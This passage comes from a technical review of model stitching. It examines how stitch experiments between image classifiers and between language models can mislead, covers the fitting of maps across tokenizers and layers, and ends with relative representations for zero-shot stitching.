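When the digit network was the receiver, every sender passed at this cut and the four later ones. A network that had learned to classify by colour appeared fully compatible with one that had learned to classify by shape.

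The table also casts doubt on using stitching to rank representations. Bansal and colleagues had done this when early layers from a sender with more training data improved a receiver. In the table, the colour-only network and the digit network each improve the other, so by this test each has the better representation. The digit network even improves when stitched to itself, so the stitch does more than translate between coordinates.

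The images used to train the stitch still contained digits, so a network trained on colour might have passed on some information about shape for the receiver to use. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by training and testing the stitch only on plain colour patches. They stitched colour-only senders into networks trained on greyscale digits, which scored 99.0% on their own task. The stitched networks reached 100% at every cut, with the receiver's digit classes now serving as labels for colours.

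Next they replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to each to make thousands of examples. These clusters were also fully compatible with the digit network. With 1,000 clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the receiver, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest cuts, 96.6% for a cut before the third block, and 100% at later cuts. The receiver's accuracy on real photographs was 76.1%.

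In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself and shifted every label by one, so that the stitch had to make the receiver classify a 7 as an 8. This worked well at later layers, so the stitch matched each class with the wrong one even though the sender and receiver had identical representations.

Finally, Smith and colleagues stitched together networks trained on different kinds of data. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and used it as the receiver for a network trained on ImageNet. On ten classes of photographs, the stitched network reached 88.4% at the last cut, above the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own task. It scored below 78.0% at every earlier cut, with 15.4% at the first.

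The birdsong result comes from the last cut, where only one linear layer of the receiver remains. A full affine stitch followed by that layer can form any linear classifier for the ten classes, provided that the layer's ten outputs are linearly independent. The 88.4% therefore shows only that the ImageNet network separates ten kinds of photograph, which is what it was trained to do. The noise experiments don't have this weakness, because stitching also worked at cuts where several blocks of the receiver remained.

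### How far the changed tasks limit the conclusion

Only the experiments on correlated images follow the usual procedure, in which the stitch is trained on a task that the receiver can already do. The experiments with colour patches, noise clusters, shifted labels and the birdsong network all train the stitch on a new task, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. They changed the task deliberately to rule out leaked information.

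With a new task, a successful stitch shows that the receiver's later layers can sort almost any well-separated clusters once an affine map has moved them to suitable places. Smith and colleagues think this is why their stitches worked. When they spread out the noise clusters, accuracy in the greyscale digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, which fits their explanation, although the drop is small. Good accuracy alone therefore cannot establish that two networks respond to the same features of an image.

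The evidence that stitches can succeed for the wrong reason comes mostly from the correlated images, where the task is very easy, so it doesn't show that stitches between networks trained for the same task usually do. Even with an untrained ResNet-18 as the sender, the stitched network could beat the digit network's own accuracy, though it did less well than with trained senders. Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained sender as a control, and on CIFAR-10 it produced a high penalty at later layers, so the same control would have exposed how easy this task is. Smith and colleagues see the untrained senders as further support for their view, since random layers also keep the colours in separate clusters. Both readings are reasonable, but a test that untrained networks pass is little evidence of how often stitching misleads on harder images.

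Smith and colleagues tried one harder pair under nearly normal conditions. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture, while a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which texture no longer predicts the class, has to rely on shape. On ordinary photographs, the texture-biased sender was compatible with the shape-biased receiver from the third block on. The opposite stitch never exceeded 49.2% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the receiver on its own. Smith and colleagues suspect this stitch failed because the shape-biased network is less accurate, so the failure doesn't show that stitching can detect a difference in the cues networks rely on.

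### Fitting the stitch on inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues accept that standard stitching misses differences in the cues that networks use. They trace the problem to invariances, which are changes to an input that leave a network's vector the same. A network that classifies by colour, for example, is invariant to shape. Standard stitching tests whether the receiver can use the sender's vectors, but not whether the two networks ignore the same changes.

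Their remedy starts by building a second image x′ for each training image x. They begin with random noise and adjust the pixels for 200 steps, until the sender's vector for x′ at the cut is nearly the same as for x:

‖f_{≤i}(x′) − f_{≤i}(x)‖ / ‖f_{≤i}(x)‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ is a small tolerance. They train the stitch on the new images, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and then test it on ordinary images.

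Suppose the sender responds only to colour, the receiver responds only to shape, and x is a 3 on a red background. The new image x′ could be red with meaningless specks in place of the digit. The sender produces the same vector for x′ as for x, but the receiver gives x′ an arbitrary label, and the stitch learns to map the sender's vector to that label. When the stitched network is tested on x, it therefore outputs the arbitrary label, while the receiver outputs "3". If the two networks had the same invariances, the receiver would have labelled both images "3" and the stitch would have passed the test.

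The method works only if the receiver provides the training target. If the stitch is trained on the true labels instead, the receiver's response to x′ is not used, and the result is much the same as in standard stitching.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also introduced a new training objective, functional latent alignment, which matches the receiver's later layers as well as the layer at the cut. If g_{j→l} stands for the receiver's layers from j+1 to l, and the receiver has k layers, the objective is

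min_T E[ Σ_{l=j}^{k−1} C_l ‖g_{j→l}(T(f_{≤i}(x))) − g_{≤l}(x)‖ / ‖g_{≤l}(x)‖ ]

The weights C_l add up to 1 and are equal by default. The first term, l = j, is direct matching divided by the size of the receiver's vector. The remaining terms penalise an error at the cut according to its effect on each later layer up to the last one before the output. An error therefore adds little to the loss if the next layers remove it and a lot if they amplify it.

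In the first experiment, one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was the receiver for four senders: the same network, a network from another random seed, a network trained first without labels, and a network trained on images in which the colour of one added pixel revealed the class. The last network did only slightly better than chance on images without the pixel. With standard stitching, all the objectives, including direct matching and functional latent alignment, gave high agreement at deep layers even for this sender. With the new images, its agreement with the receiver fell to chance, except when the stitch learned from the true labels. Agreement also fell faster with depth when the sender's training differed more from the receiver's.

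The second experiment tested whether the stitched network relied on pixel cues absent from both networks' training data. The sender had been trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10, and the images used for the stitch contained pixel patterns that predicted the class. Athanasiadis and colleagues moved these patterns to the wrong classes and measured how much agreement dropped. With standard stitching, it dropped under every objective, so the stitches had learned to use the patterns. The new images removed most of this effect.

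They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially robust ones, which had also been trained on images slightly altered to cause mistakes. Earlier stitching work had found the two kinds functionally similar. Standard stitching on normal images gave the same result, but the new method revealed clear differences. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other pairing, including two ordinary networks. This suggests that robust training leads networks towards the same invariances.

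These results address the objection that Smith and colleagues' images were too simple. The main findings also held for VGG-16 and two vision transformers. But Athanasiadis and colleagues found no objective that was best in every case. In a small transformer, stitches trained on the receiver's output probabilities still used some of the new cues. In a larger one, the same objective failed to recover the identity map when the sender and receiver were the same network. They also point out that no one has an independent measure of true functional similarity to check the scores against. The method may also be too strict, because the constructed images start as noise, and two networks may respond differently to them even if they treat every real photograph the same way.

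### Requiring a good stitch in each direction

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define functional similarity in terms of information. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two networks' representations of the same input, and Y the correct answer. Z₁ is a Markov blanket between Z₂ and Y if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the amount of information Z₂ adds about Y once Z₁ is known. If it is zero, Z₁ contains all the information that Z₂ has about Y. The two representations are functionally similar for the task if each is a Markov blanket for the other.

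They prove that if the receiver makes the best possible use of its own vectors, a perfect stitch from Z₁ to Z₂ exists exactly when Z₁ is a Markov blanket between Z₂ and Y. The proof allows stitches of any complexity. For real stitches, they replace total information with usable information, which counts only what a limited family of maps can extract. One working stitch therefore establishes half of the claim. Their score is the relative accuracy in the worse of the two directions:

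S(Z₁, Z₂) = min( S(Z₁→Z₂), S(Z₂→Z₁) )

Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks. Many pairs had similar scores in both directions, but a sizeable share had very different ones. The networks were all image classifiers, none of them transformers, and each stitch joined networks of the same general type.

The two-direction rule handles Hernandez and colleagues' puzzle well because a late layer could feed an early one but not the other way around, so the lower of the two scores is low for distant layers.

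The problem of different cues remains. In Smith and colleagues' table, stitching works in both directions between the colour network and the digit network, so the pair gets full marks. The definition leads to the same result because, on correlated images, colour and shape each determine the answer completely, and someone who knows one learns nothing more about the answer from the other.

Similarity under this definition depends on the task and the family of stitches. Almudévar and Ortega show that two representations that are similar for a detailed task are also similar for any coarser version of it. They checked this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, and the scores were higher for the groups, with rare exceptions. A working stitch on a detailed task is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than one on a coarse task. But more detailed labels would not have helped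 with the correlated digits, because colour and shape always agree there. Only images in which colour and shape vary independently can distinguish the two networks.

### Why a failed stitch is also weak evidence

A stitch can fail even when a good map exists. As described earlier, Mai and colleagues roughly doubled the accuracy of one stitch between vision models by changing how they trained it. They also found a reason direct matching can go wrong at early cuts. Their stitches reproduced the receiver's vectors at the cut with errors of around a thousandth, but the errors were much larger by the final layer, probably because the frozen layers in between amplified them.

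The randomness of stitch training can also make results unstable, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes. When Smith and colleagues stitched noise clusters into one VGG19 network at an early layer, accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80% depending on the stitch's starting values.

Stitching may also fail because the sender is a weaker model. When Mai and colleagues used CLIP, the weakest of their four vision models, as the sender, the stitched networks could not match the stronger receivers. With CLIP as the receiver, stitching worked well. They suggest that a weak sender discards details that the receiver cannot recover. In that case the failure reflects a real difference between the models, but comparing their accuracies would have shown it more easily.

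Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two networks are dissimilar. The test is so permissive that a failure should indicate a difference between the networks, but only if the researcher has first ruled out poor training.

### What a convincing test must include

A researcher who wants to claim that two layers are functionally similar should name the task and the kind of stitch, and the test should include:

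- The same stitch with an untrained sender, and inserted into each network on its own. If the untrained sender does equally well, the result says nothing about what the trained sender has learned.
- Stitches in both directions, between distant layers as well as matching ones. If distant layers score just as high, the test cannot identify which layers correspond.
- Images on which the likely cues disagree, such as digits on random backgrounds, or images built to be indistinguishable to the sender.
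- A comparison of the stitched network's answers with the receiver's, image by image, and a check that the vectors after the cut resemble the receiver's own.
- Several starting points and training objectives before reporting a failure.

Fitting the stitch on data unrelated to the final task also helps. Mai and colleagues trained a stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 on 1.1 million general images by matching the receiver's final vectors. A linear classifier on top of the stitched network reached 53.8% on satellite images, compared with 54.7% with a stitch fitted on satellite images. Because the general-purpose stitch was trained without task labels, it could not have learned to classify satellite images itself.

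## Stitching language models

Almost all the networks in the experiments so far classify images, so each gives one answer per input. A language model instead gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and does this at each position in the text. A stitch between two language models therefore has to convert a vector at every position. The receiver's later layers combine vectors from different positions, so a bad conversion at one token can spoil the predictions for all the tokens after it.

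### What passes through the stitch

The vector at each position is the residual stream, to which every layer adds its result. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, write the work of one layer as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + f_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_{ℓ−1} is the vector that enters layer ℓ and f_ℓ is everything the layer computes. In a transformer this includes attention, the step that brings in information from earlier positions. If we cut the model between two layers, these vectors are all that the second part receives. After the last layer, the output head, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, turns the vector into a score for each token. The scores then become probabilities.

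The usual test of a stitched language model is its next-token loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Raising e to this loss gives the perplexity. A model that always split its probability equally among 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

Two models from the same lineage may not need a map between them. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives an example from OLMo 2, an open language model. Fine-tuning on example answers had made the model worse at a judgement task, but a hybrid of the original model's first 16 layers and the fine-tuned model's later layers did as well as the original, without a map to convert the vectors.

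Some token positions are harder to convert between model lineages than others. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* that the first token's vector can be extremely large and barely depend on the text. Replacing it disrupted the receiving model's attention for the rest of the output.

### Pairing tokens and layers

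To fit a map by direct matching, a researcher runs the same text through both models and pairs the vectors token by token. This is easy if the models share a tokenizer. If they don't, some tokens have no exact counterpart. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The unbelievable result." and two open models, Qwen3 and Ministral-3:

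| Character position | Qwen3 token ending there | Ministral-3 token ending there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The | The |
| 9 | none | unbel |
| 12 | none | iev |
| 16 | unbelievable | able |
| 23 | result | result |
| 24 | full stop | full stop |

Four of the boundaries match. The Ministral tokens that end at characters 9 and 12 end inside a Qwen token, and there are two ways to pair them. One is to go back to the last shared boundary, as in the example's source. Both tokens then get Qwen's vector for "The", which contains nothing about "unbel". The other is to go forward to the first token that ends at the same character or later, the rule used in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026). Both tokens then get Qwen's vector at character 16, which already covers the whole word. Either way, the map learns from pairs in which one model has processed more text than the other, and there are more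 of these pairs when the tokenizers' boundaries differ more.

Layers also have to be matched between the two models. The work on Qwen3 and Ministral-3 maps the vectors that attention stores for earlier tokens, and it uses three sender layers for each receiver layer because three predicted the receiver's vectors better than one. Information that one model keeps in a single layer may be spread over several layers in another, in which case a stitch from only one layer can't capture all of it.

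### Affine maps within a model family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) avoided the token problem by stitching only models of the same family, which share a tokenizer and training data. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families.

For each pair they trained two affine maps together. T↑ goes up from the smaller model A to the larger model B, and T↓ goes down from B to A. If h_A and h_B are the two models' vectors for the same token, the loss is

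L = MSE(T↑(h_A), h_B) + MSE(T↓(h_B), h_A) + α·MSE(T↓(T↑(h_A)), h_A) + α·MSE(T↑(T↓(h_B)), h_B)

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms are direct matching in each direction. The last two are an inversion penalty: going up and back down, or down and back up, should return the original vector. The weight α is 1, which worked well in a comparison of several values. The final term can't reach zero in general. GPT-2 medium's vectors have 1,024 entries and GPT-2 small's have 768, so a trip down and back up has to lose something.

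Chen and colleagues chose a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer in the larger one whose vectors were most strongly correlated with it. For GPT-2 this joined layer 6 of 12 to layer 10 of 24. The Gemma cut was later, at about three quarters of the depth. They fitted the maps on 180,000 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and tested them on another 1,000. These are the next-token losses:

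| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance. That is fair for GPT-2, but stitching Gemma 2B into 9B raises perplexity from about 11 to 27.

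They also observe that the weaker model limits the result. When it is the sender, its early layers have extracted less information from the text, and an affine map can't recover the missing information. Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gives almost exactly the same loss as GPT-2 small alone, so the larger model's remaining layers, more than half of its depth, brought no improvement. When the weaker model is the receiver, it gets vectors from a better model, but the map has to compress them into fewer dimensions and the weaker model's layers have to do the remaining computation.

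This can't be the whole explanation, because the other five stitches are clearly worse than the weaker model on its own. For Gemma, the inversion penalty helps to show why. Mapping the 2B model's vectors into the 9B model's space and straight back raised the 2B model's loss only from 2.52 to 2.53, so the mapped vectors still contained nearly all the information the 2B model uses. But the loss was 3.28 when the 9B model's layers processed the same mapped vectors, so the information was in a form that those layers could not use well.

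Affine maps like these can also transfer steering vectors and other interpretability tools from one model to another, which was Chen and colleagues' main reason for fitting them. They left stitching between model families to future work.

### Another model's output head

Gorbett and Jana stitched models from different families at the output end of the network. The sender runs all of its layers, an affine map converts its final vector, and the receiver applies only its output head. They fitted each map by least squares on 4,000 examples. To generate text, the stitched model repeatedly picks the highest-scoring token and adds it to the text.

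There is a simple reason to expect this to work. Let z_s and z_r be the final vectors of the sender and the receiver, and U_s and U_r their output heads. If the two models share a vocabulary and give every token the same score, then U_r z_r = U_s z_s, and so

z_r = U_r† U_s z_s

as long as the columns of U_r are linearly independent. This is a linear map, and it exists however differently the two models arrived at their predictions. Gorbett and Jana cite a more general theorem about linear identifiability, which guarantees such a map only for models with matching architectures, objectives and data.

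The experiments covered 34 pairs of instruction-tuned models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For open-ended text, the models answered 100 prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset, and two other language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. The good pairs scored between 3.9 and 4.7, and their text was mostly coherent. The large models tested on their own scored between 6.5 and 7.1. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 4.0 on its own, so even the best stitched pairs were not far above it.

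Among the 23 pairs of larger models, quality depended strongly on the tokenizers. Gorbett and Jana found that the quality score had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of tokens that match position by position when both tokenizers split the same text, and of 0.82 with the overlap between the two vocabularies.

These correlations come largely from two clusters. Among the listed pairs, every large-model failure but one has a Gemma model or Mistral-7B as the receiver, so something about those receivers other than their tokenizers could be responsible. A stitch between two large Gemma models would help separate these explanations, but none is listed. The remaining failure also shows that token match isn't the only factor. Mistral-Nemo into Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13 and the reverse scored 1.86, although the token match is the same in both directions.

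Gorbett and Jana also report that every sender with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced poor text, even with a perfectly matching tokenizer. Llama-3.2-1B into Llama-3-8B scored 1.83. The small senders they list have at most 1 billion parameters and the next size up is 4 billion, so the threshold could be anywhere in between. They attribute the poor text to the sender's limited capacity, but Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.0 on its own and 1.18 through Llama's output head, so it could produce better text than the stitched model did. Chen and colleagues stitched the even smaller GPT-2 small successfully, but they measured the loss on existing text, where the model gets the correct previous tokens at every step. When a model generates its own text, one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest.

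The second test was 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Gorbett and Jana ran it twice for the same pair of models, once in the main comparison and once while testing different layers:

| Direction | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Stitched, main comparison | Stitched, layer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B into Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% | 58% |

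They conclude that mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one works much better than the reverse. In the main comparison, Qwen lost 2 points and Llama lost 10, but in the layer test each stitched model scored exactly what its sender scored alone. With 100 questions, the margin of error is almost 10 points either way, so the extra loss from weak to strong is uncertain. It is clearer that the stitched model's score tracks the sender's, as we should expect when the sender has already computed the answer and the receiver only converts it into a letter.

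The text used to fit the map also matters. In a similar test on embedding models, Gorbett and Jana trained a classifier on one model's embeddings and applied it to mapped embeddings from another. When the map was fitted on the task's own texts, accuracy on news articles stayed near 92%. Maps fitted only on Wikipedia and film reviews gave between 71% and 86%. On a question-sorting task, they gave 58% to 66%, compared with about 96% for a classifier with the full training data. These losses suggest that a good part of the fit is specific to the kind of text, although Gorbett and Jana consider the maps largely independent of the task.

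### Conflicting results in the middle layers

Gorbett and Jana then varied the layer at which they stitched Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3-8B, which has 32. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, accuracy on MMLU was 0% in both directions, and the stitched models produced fragments of rare words. One layer before the end, Qwen into Llama reached 67%, while Llama into Qwen was still at 0%. Stitching worked in both directions only after the last layer. They conclude that separate language models are linearly compatible only near the output, and that this compatibility is not evidence of shared reasoning.

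Chen and colleagues' stitches worked halfway through GPT-2 small, so the two papers seem to disagree. Several differences could explain it:

- **Training data.** Chen and colleagues' pairs learned from the same text. Qwen and Llama come from different companies with different data.
- **Tokenizers.** These are unlikely to be the cause. Qwen's and Llama's tokens match 92.5% of the time, and the same pairing of tokens worked at the last layer.
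- **Objective.** Both papers fit affine maps by minimising squared error. Chen and colleagues' inversion penalty improved their results, but it is hard to see its absence reducing accuracy to zero.
- **Measure.** Next-token loss gives partial credit, while an MMLU answer is right or wrong. That could make a moderate loss of quality look worse, but guessing would give 25%.

A difference in procedure seems more likely. In an ordinary stitch, the mapped vector passes through all the receiver's remaining layers. Gorbett and Jana describe decoding the mapped vectors "through the target LM head" (the receiver's output head) and mention no step that runs the layers in between. If they skipped those layers, the zeros are weak evidence about the two models, because an output head decodes even its own model's middle layers poorly.

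Kotama and colleagues sent the vectors of a Pythia model to its own output head after only some of its 32 layers. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, the full model scored 65.3%. It scored 40.6% after 17 layers and 26.8%, about chance, after 5 layers.

Gorbett and Jana also report that every map, including those at the middle layers, fitted its training pairs with an error of around 10⁻¹². This is very unlikely to be the distance between the mapped vectors and the real ones. An affine map has about 4,000 coefficients for each output number, far too few to match 1.55 million pairs exactly, and the training loss in another of their experiments is above 1. The figure may instead be the precision with which the program solved the regression equations, in which case it doesn't measure how good the middle-layer maps were.

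### Stitches across families in 2026

In their main experiment, Kotama and colleagues did run the remaining layers. They joined the Pythia model to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size state from token to token instead of attending to stored tokens. The architectures are very different, but the two models were otherwise well suited to stitching. They share a tokenizer, have 32 layers each and vectors of the same size, and were trained mostly on the same collection of text.

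Their stitch is a small nonlinear network that maps both models' vectors into a common space and back out again. They trained it to reconstruct each model's vectors and to bring the two models' vectors for the same token close together. For comparison, they also fitted a plain affine map at each cut. These are the accuracies on ARC-Easy, where RWKV alone scored 61.8%:

| Layers from the sender | RWKV into Pythia, nonlinear | RWKV into Pythia, affine | Pythia into RWKV, nonlinear | Pythia into RWKV, affine |
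|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6% | 41.9% | 62.2% | 60.2% |
| 9 | 59.0% | 43.1% | 57.3% | 56.0% |
| 17 | 48.6% | 34.8% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 25 | 47.0% | 39.4% | 59.6% | 59.2% |

An affine map is enough to stitch Pythia's early layers to RWKV's later layers at every depth. After 17 layers of Pythia, RWKV's remaining 15 layers raise the accuracy to 57.5%, compared with 40.6% when Pythia's own output head is applied at that point. RWKV's later layers can therefore improve predictions using vectors from a model with a different architecture. An affine map from RWKV to Pythia does much worse, though still better than guessing.

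Some of the loss occurs even without changing models. When Kotama and colleagues took Pythia's own vectors after 17 layers, passed them through the nonlinear stitch and returned them to Pythia, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.4%, nearly half the drop they saw with RWKV as the sender.

The stitched models were much worse on ordinary prose. With five layers of Pythia feeding RWKV, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV alone and 16.2 for Pythia. The nonlinear stitch was trained only on short instructions and answers. An affine map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced perplexity to 21.7, so much of the increase came from the choice of training text. With the affine map, loss was 0.65 higher than RWKV's own, within the range of 0.21 to 0.92 that Chen and colleagues found when stitching models from the same family. The comparison is rough because the test texts differ and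 this stitch comes early in the network.

The geometry of the two models did not indicate that stitching would work. The average CKA between layers at the same depth was 0.05, and a linear map could predict the vectors of almost any layer in one model from those of almost any layer in the other. The success of stitching therefore doesn't show that layer 17 does the same job in both models.

Kotama and colleagues' models shared a tokenizer and most of their training text, so this experiment can't show whether either is necessary. In a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, Tedeschini removed both conditions by stitching Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models to one another. Tedeschini reports working hybrids that lose about as much as stitches within a family, with Llama-3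 into Qwen-2.5 giving especially coherent results. Gorbett and Jana found nothing at the middle layers in this direction and one other.

Tedeschini takes the results as support for a shared semantic space, but two details make this less certain. In plots of the hidden vectors, the stitched vectors form separate clusters from the receiver's own vectors for the same tokens, much like the unusual vectors that Balogh and Jelasity detected in image classifiers. Some hybrids also worked when the sender's tokenizer decoded the receiver's output, although the same token number stands for different text in the two vocabularies. Tedeschini sees this as a sign of deep semantic agreement, but the stitch could also have learned to relabel the receiver's outputs, as a stitch did when Smith and colleagues made a digit network label every 7 as an 8.

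A mapped vector can closely match the receiving model's own vector without being usable by that model. Cárdenas Piepereit trained nonlinear maps between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. For new questions, the mapped vector was closer to the receiver's own vector for the same question than to 19 others in 45% to 50% of cases. Cárdenas Piepereit then placed a single mapped vector into the receiver at the end of an otherwise empty prompt and checked whether the output resembled the original question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the output resembled the question in 7 of 30 attempts, compared with none when the vector came from a different question. With Mistral-7B as the receiver, it never did. This test is harder than ordinary stitching because one vector has to carry the whole question. Thirty attempts is also a small sample.

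The same gap can appear within a model family. Kotama and colleagues cite a negative result by Zhang and Xin (2026), whose linear map between small Pythia models explained 88% of the variance. Replacing the receiver's vectors with the mapped ones still made the receiver worse at tasks with several reasoning steps. Zhang and Xin argue that training should target how the receiver uses the vectors, but this would bring back the problems of task-loss matching.

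The disagreement about middle layers would take fairly little compute to settle. A researcher could repeat Gorbett and Jana's layer test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, fit the maps on general text, run all the receiver's remaining layers, and measure both next-token loss and MMLU accuracy. They should also run the same program on each model stitched to itself, where performance should not drop, on a pair from one family, such as Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, and on an untrained sender. If the middle-layer stitches worked across families, the zeros would have come from the procedure. If they worked only within a family, the next step would be to train small models that differ only in their data or only in their tokenizer, and see which difference breaks the stitch.

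## Relative representations: describing an input by its similarity to shared examples

The stitches described so far must be fitted separately for each pair of networks. Another approach rewrites each network's vectors into a form that is the same for both, so no stitch is needed. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, did this by representing each input as its similarities to a fixed list of other inputs. They started from an observation about autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. When they trained the same autoencoder several times, the resulting clouds of vectors looked roughly like rotated or reflected copies of one another.

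### From coordinates to similarities

The inputs on the fixed list are the anchors. Choose k of them and compute their vectors a₁ to a_k in one network. The relative representation of any other input, with vector x in that network, is

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_k))

The second network uses the same anchors in the same order but computes its own vectors for them. An anchor can also be a matched pair of inputs, such as a sentence and its translation, with each network encoding one of the two.

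If the second network's space is a rotated or reflected copy of the first, enlarged by a factor c > 0, then x becomes cQx and a becomes cQa, where Q is orthogonal, and

cos(cQx, cQa) = c²xᵀQᵀQa / (c‖Qx‖ · c‖Qa‖) = xᵀa / (‖x‖ ‖a‖) = cos(x, a)

because QᵀQ = I and Q leaves lengths unchanged. Other changes to the space do alter the result, as an example with x = (3, 4) and two anchors shows:

| Change to the space | x | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Relative representation |
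|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | (−4, 3) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Double the first axis | (6, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| Add (1, 0) to every vector | (4, 4) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.71, 1) |

Subtracting the average vector first removes any shift. Moschella and colleagues relied on the normalisation layers inside most networks to keep the vectors roughly centred. Unequal stretching is harder to correct, and the method assumes there is little of it.

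They tested this assumption on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different text. Using 300 random words as anchors, they computed the relative representations of about 20,000 words in one set and searched for the most similar representations in the other. The correct word usually came first. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, compared with 0 for the original vectors.

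The local neighbourhoods agreed less well. The lists of each word's ten nearest neighbours had an average overlap of 34% in one direction and 39% in the other, which corresponds to five or six shared words out of ten. The original paper described these figures as the share of neighbourhoods that matched exactly, but Maiorca's thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, corrects this.

### Stitching without training a stitch

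If two networks give nearly the same relative representations, then a decoder trained on one network's representations should also work with the other's. The decoder is the part that turns the representation into an output, such as a classifier or the second half of an autoencoder. Moschella and colleagues call this zero-shot stitching, because nothing is trained after the two parts are joined. The decoder needs training on relative representations beforehand, but this lowers accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way scored 87.7%, compared with 87.9% for ordinary ones, and on CIFAR-100, 66.7% compared with 68.9%.

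Their first experiment joined autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. Averaged over four image datasets, the reconstruction error of ordinary autoencoders rose from 1.6 to 100.6 when one run's decoder received another run's vectors. With relative representations, it rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Relative representations made the stitched error 5 to 35 times lower, depending on the dataset, but the average was still about three times that without stitching.

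The second experiment joined different text encoders, including two versions of BERT, to classifiers trained on one another's relative representations. The scores are weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy:

| Task | Classifier's own encoder | Another encoder | Another encoder, ordinary vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 88.1% | 75.9% | 21.5% |
| Topics (DBpedia) | 97.4% | 80.5% | 7.0% |
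| Positive or negative reviews | 85.1% | 72.4% | 49.6% |
| Reviews by number of stars | 48.9% | 33.2% | 19.0% |

In the third experiment, each language had its own encoder, and machine-translated reviews served as anchors. A classifier trained only on English product reviews scored 90.1% on English, 82.8% on Spanish, 78.5% on French and 65.7% on Japanese. When Wikipedia sentences replaced the reviews as anchors, the Spanish and French scores fell to 78.5% and 70.4%, while the Japanese score stayed about the same. The anchors therefore don't have to come from the task's own data, although using that data can help.

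On images, switching encoders reduced accuracy more when the task was harder. In sorting CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, a classifier trained on one vision transformer scored 91.9% with its own encoder and 77% to 84% with three others. On ImageNet's thousand classes, accuracy fell from 78.9% to between 31% and 48%.

Later methods do much better on similar tasks, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The thesis also describes uses of the idea in reinforcement learning and in comparing brain scans of different people shown the same stimuli.

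### Using the anchors to fit a map

Most existing classifiers were trained on ordinary vectors, so they can't use relative representations. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* by treating the anchors as paired examples and fitting a map directly from one space to the other. This is the direct matching described in earlier sections, with the network cut at the encoder's final vector. Before fitting the map, they rescaled each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1, and padded the shorter vectors with zeros if the two spaces had different dimensions.

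They compared several kinds of map across six image encoders and seven text encoders, with a linear classifier as the decoder:

| Task | No stitching | Relative representations | Affine map | Linear map | Orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 80% | 92% | 88% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 30% | 68% | 62% | 71% |
| TREC | 87% | 36% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| DBpedia | 78% | 16% | 66% | 62% | 66% |

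The orthogonal map did about as well as the affine one, so Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the encoders' spaces differ mostly by a rotation or reflection. Overfitting could also explain why the unrestricted linear map did worse, since there were only about as many anchors as dimensions.

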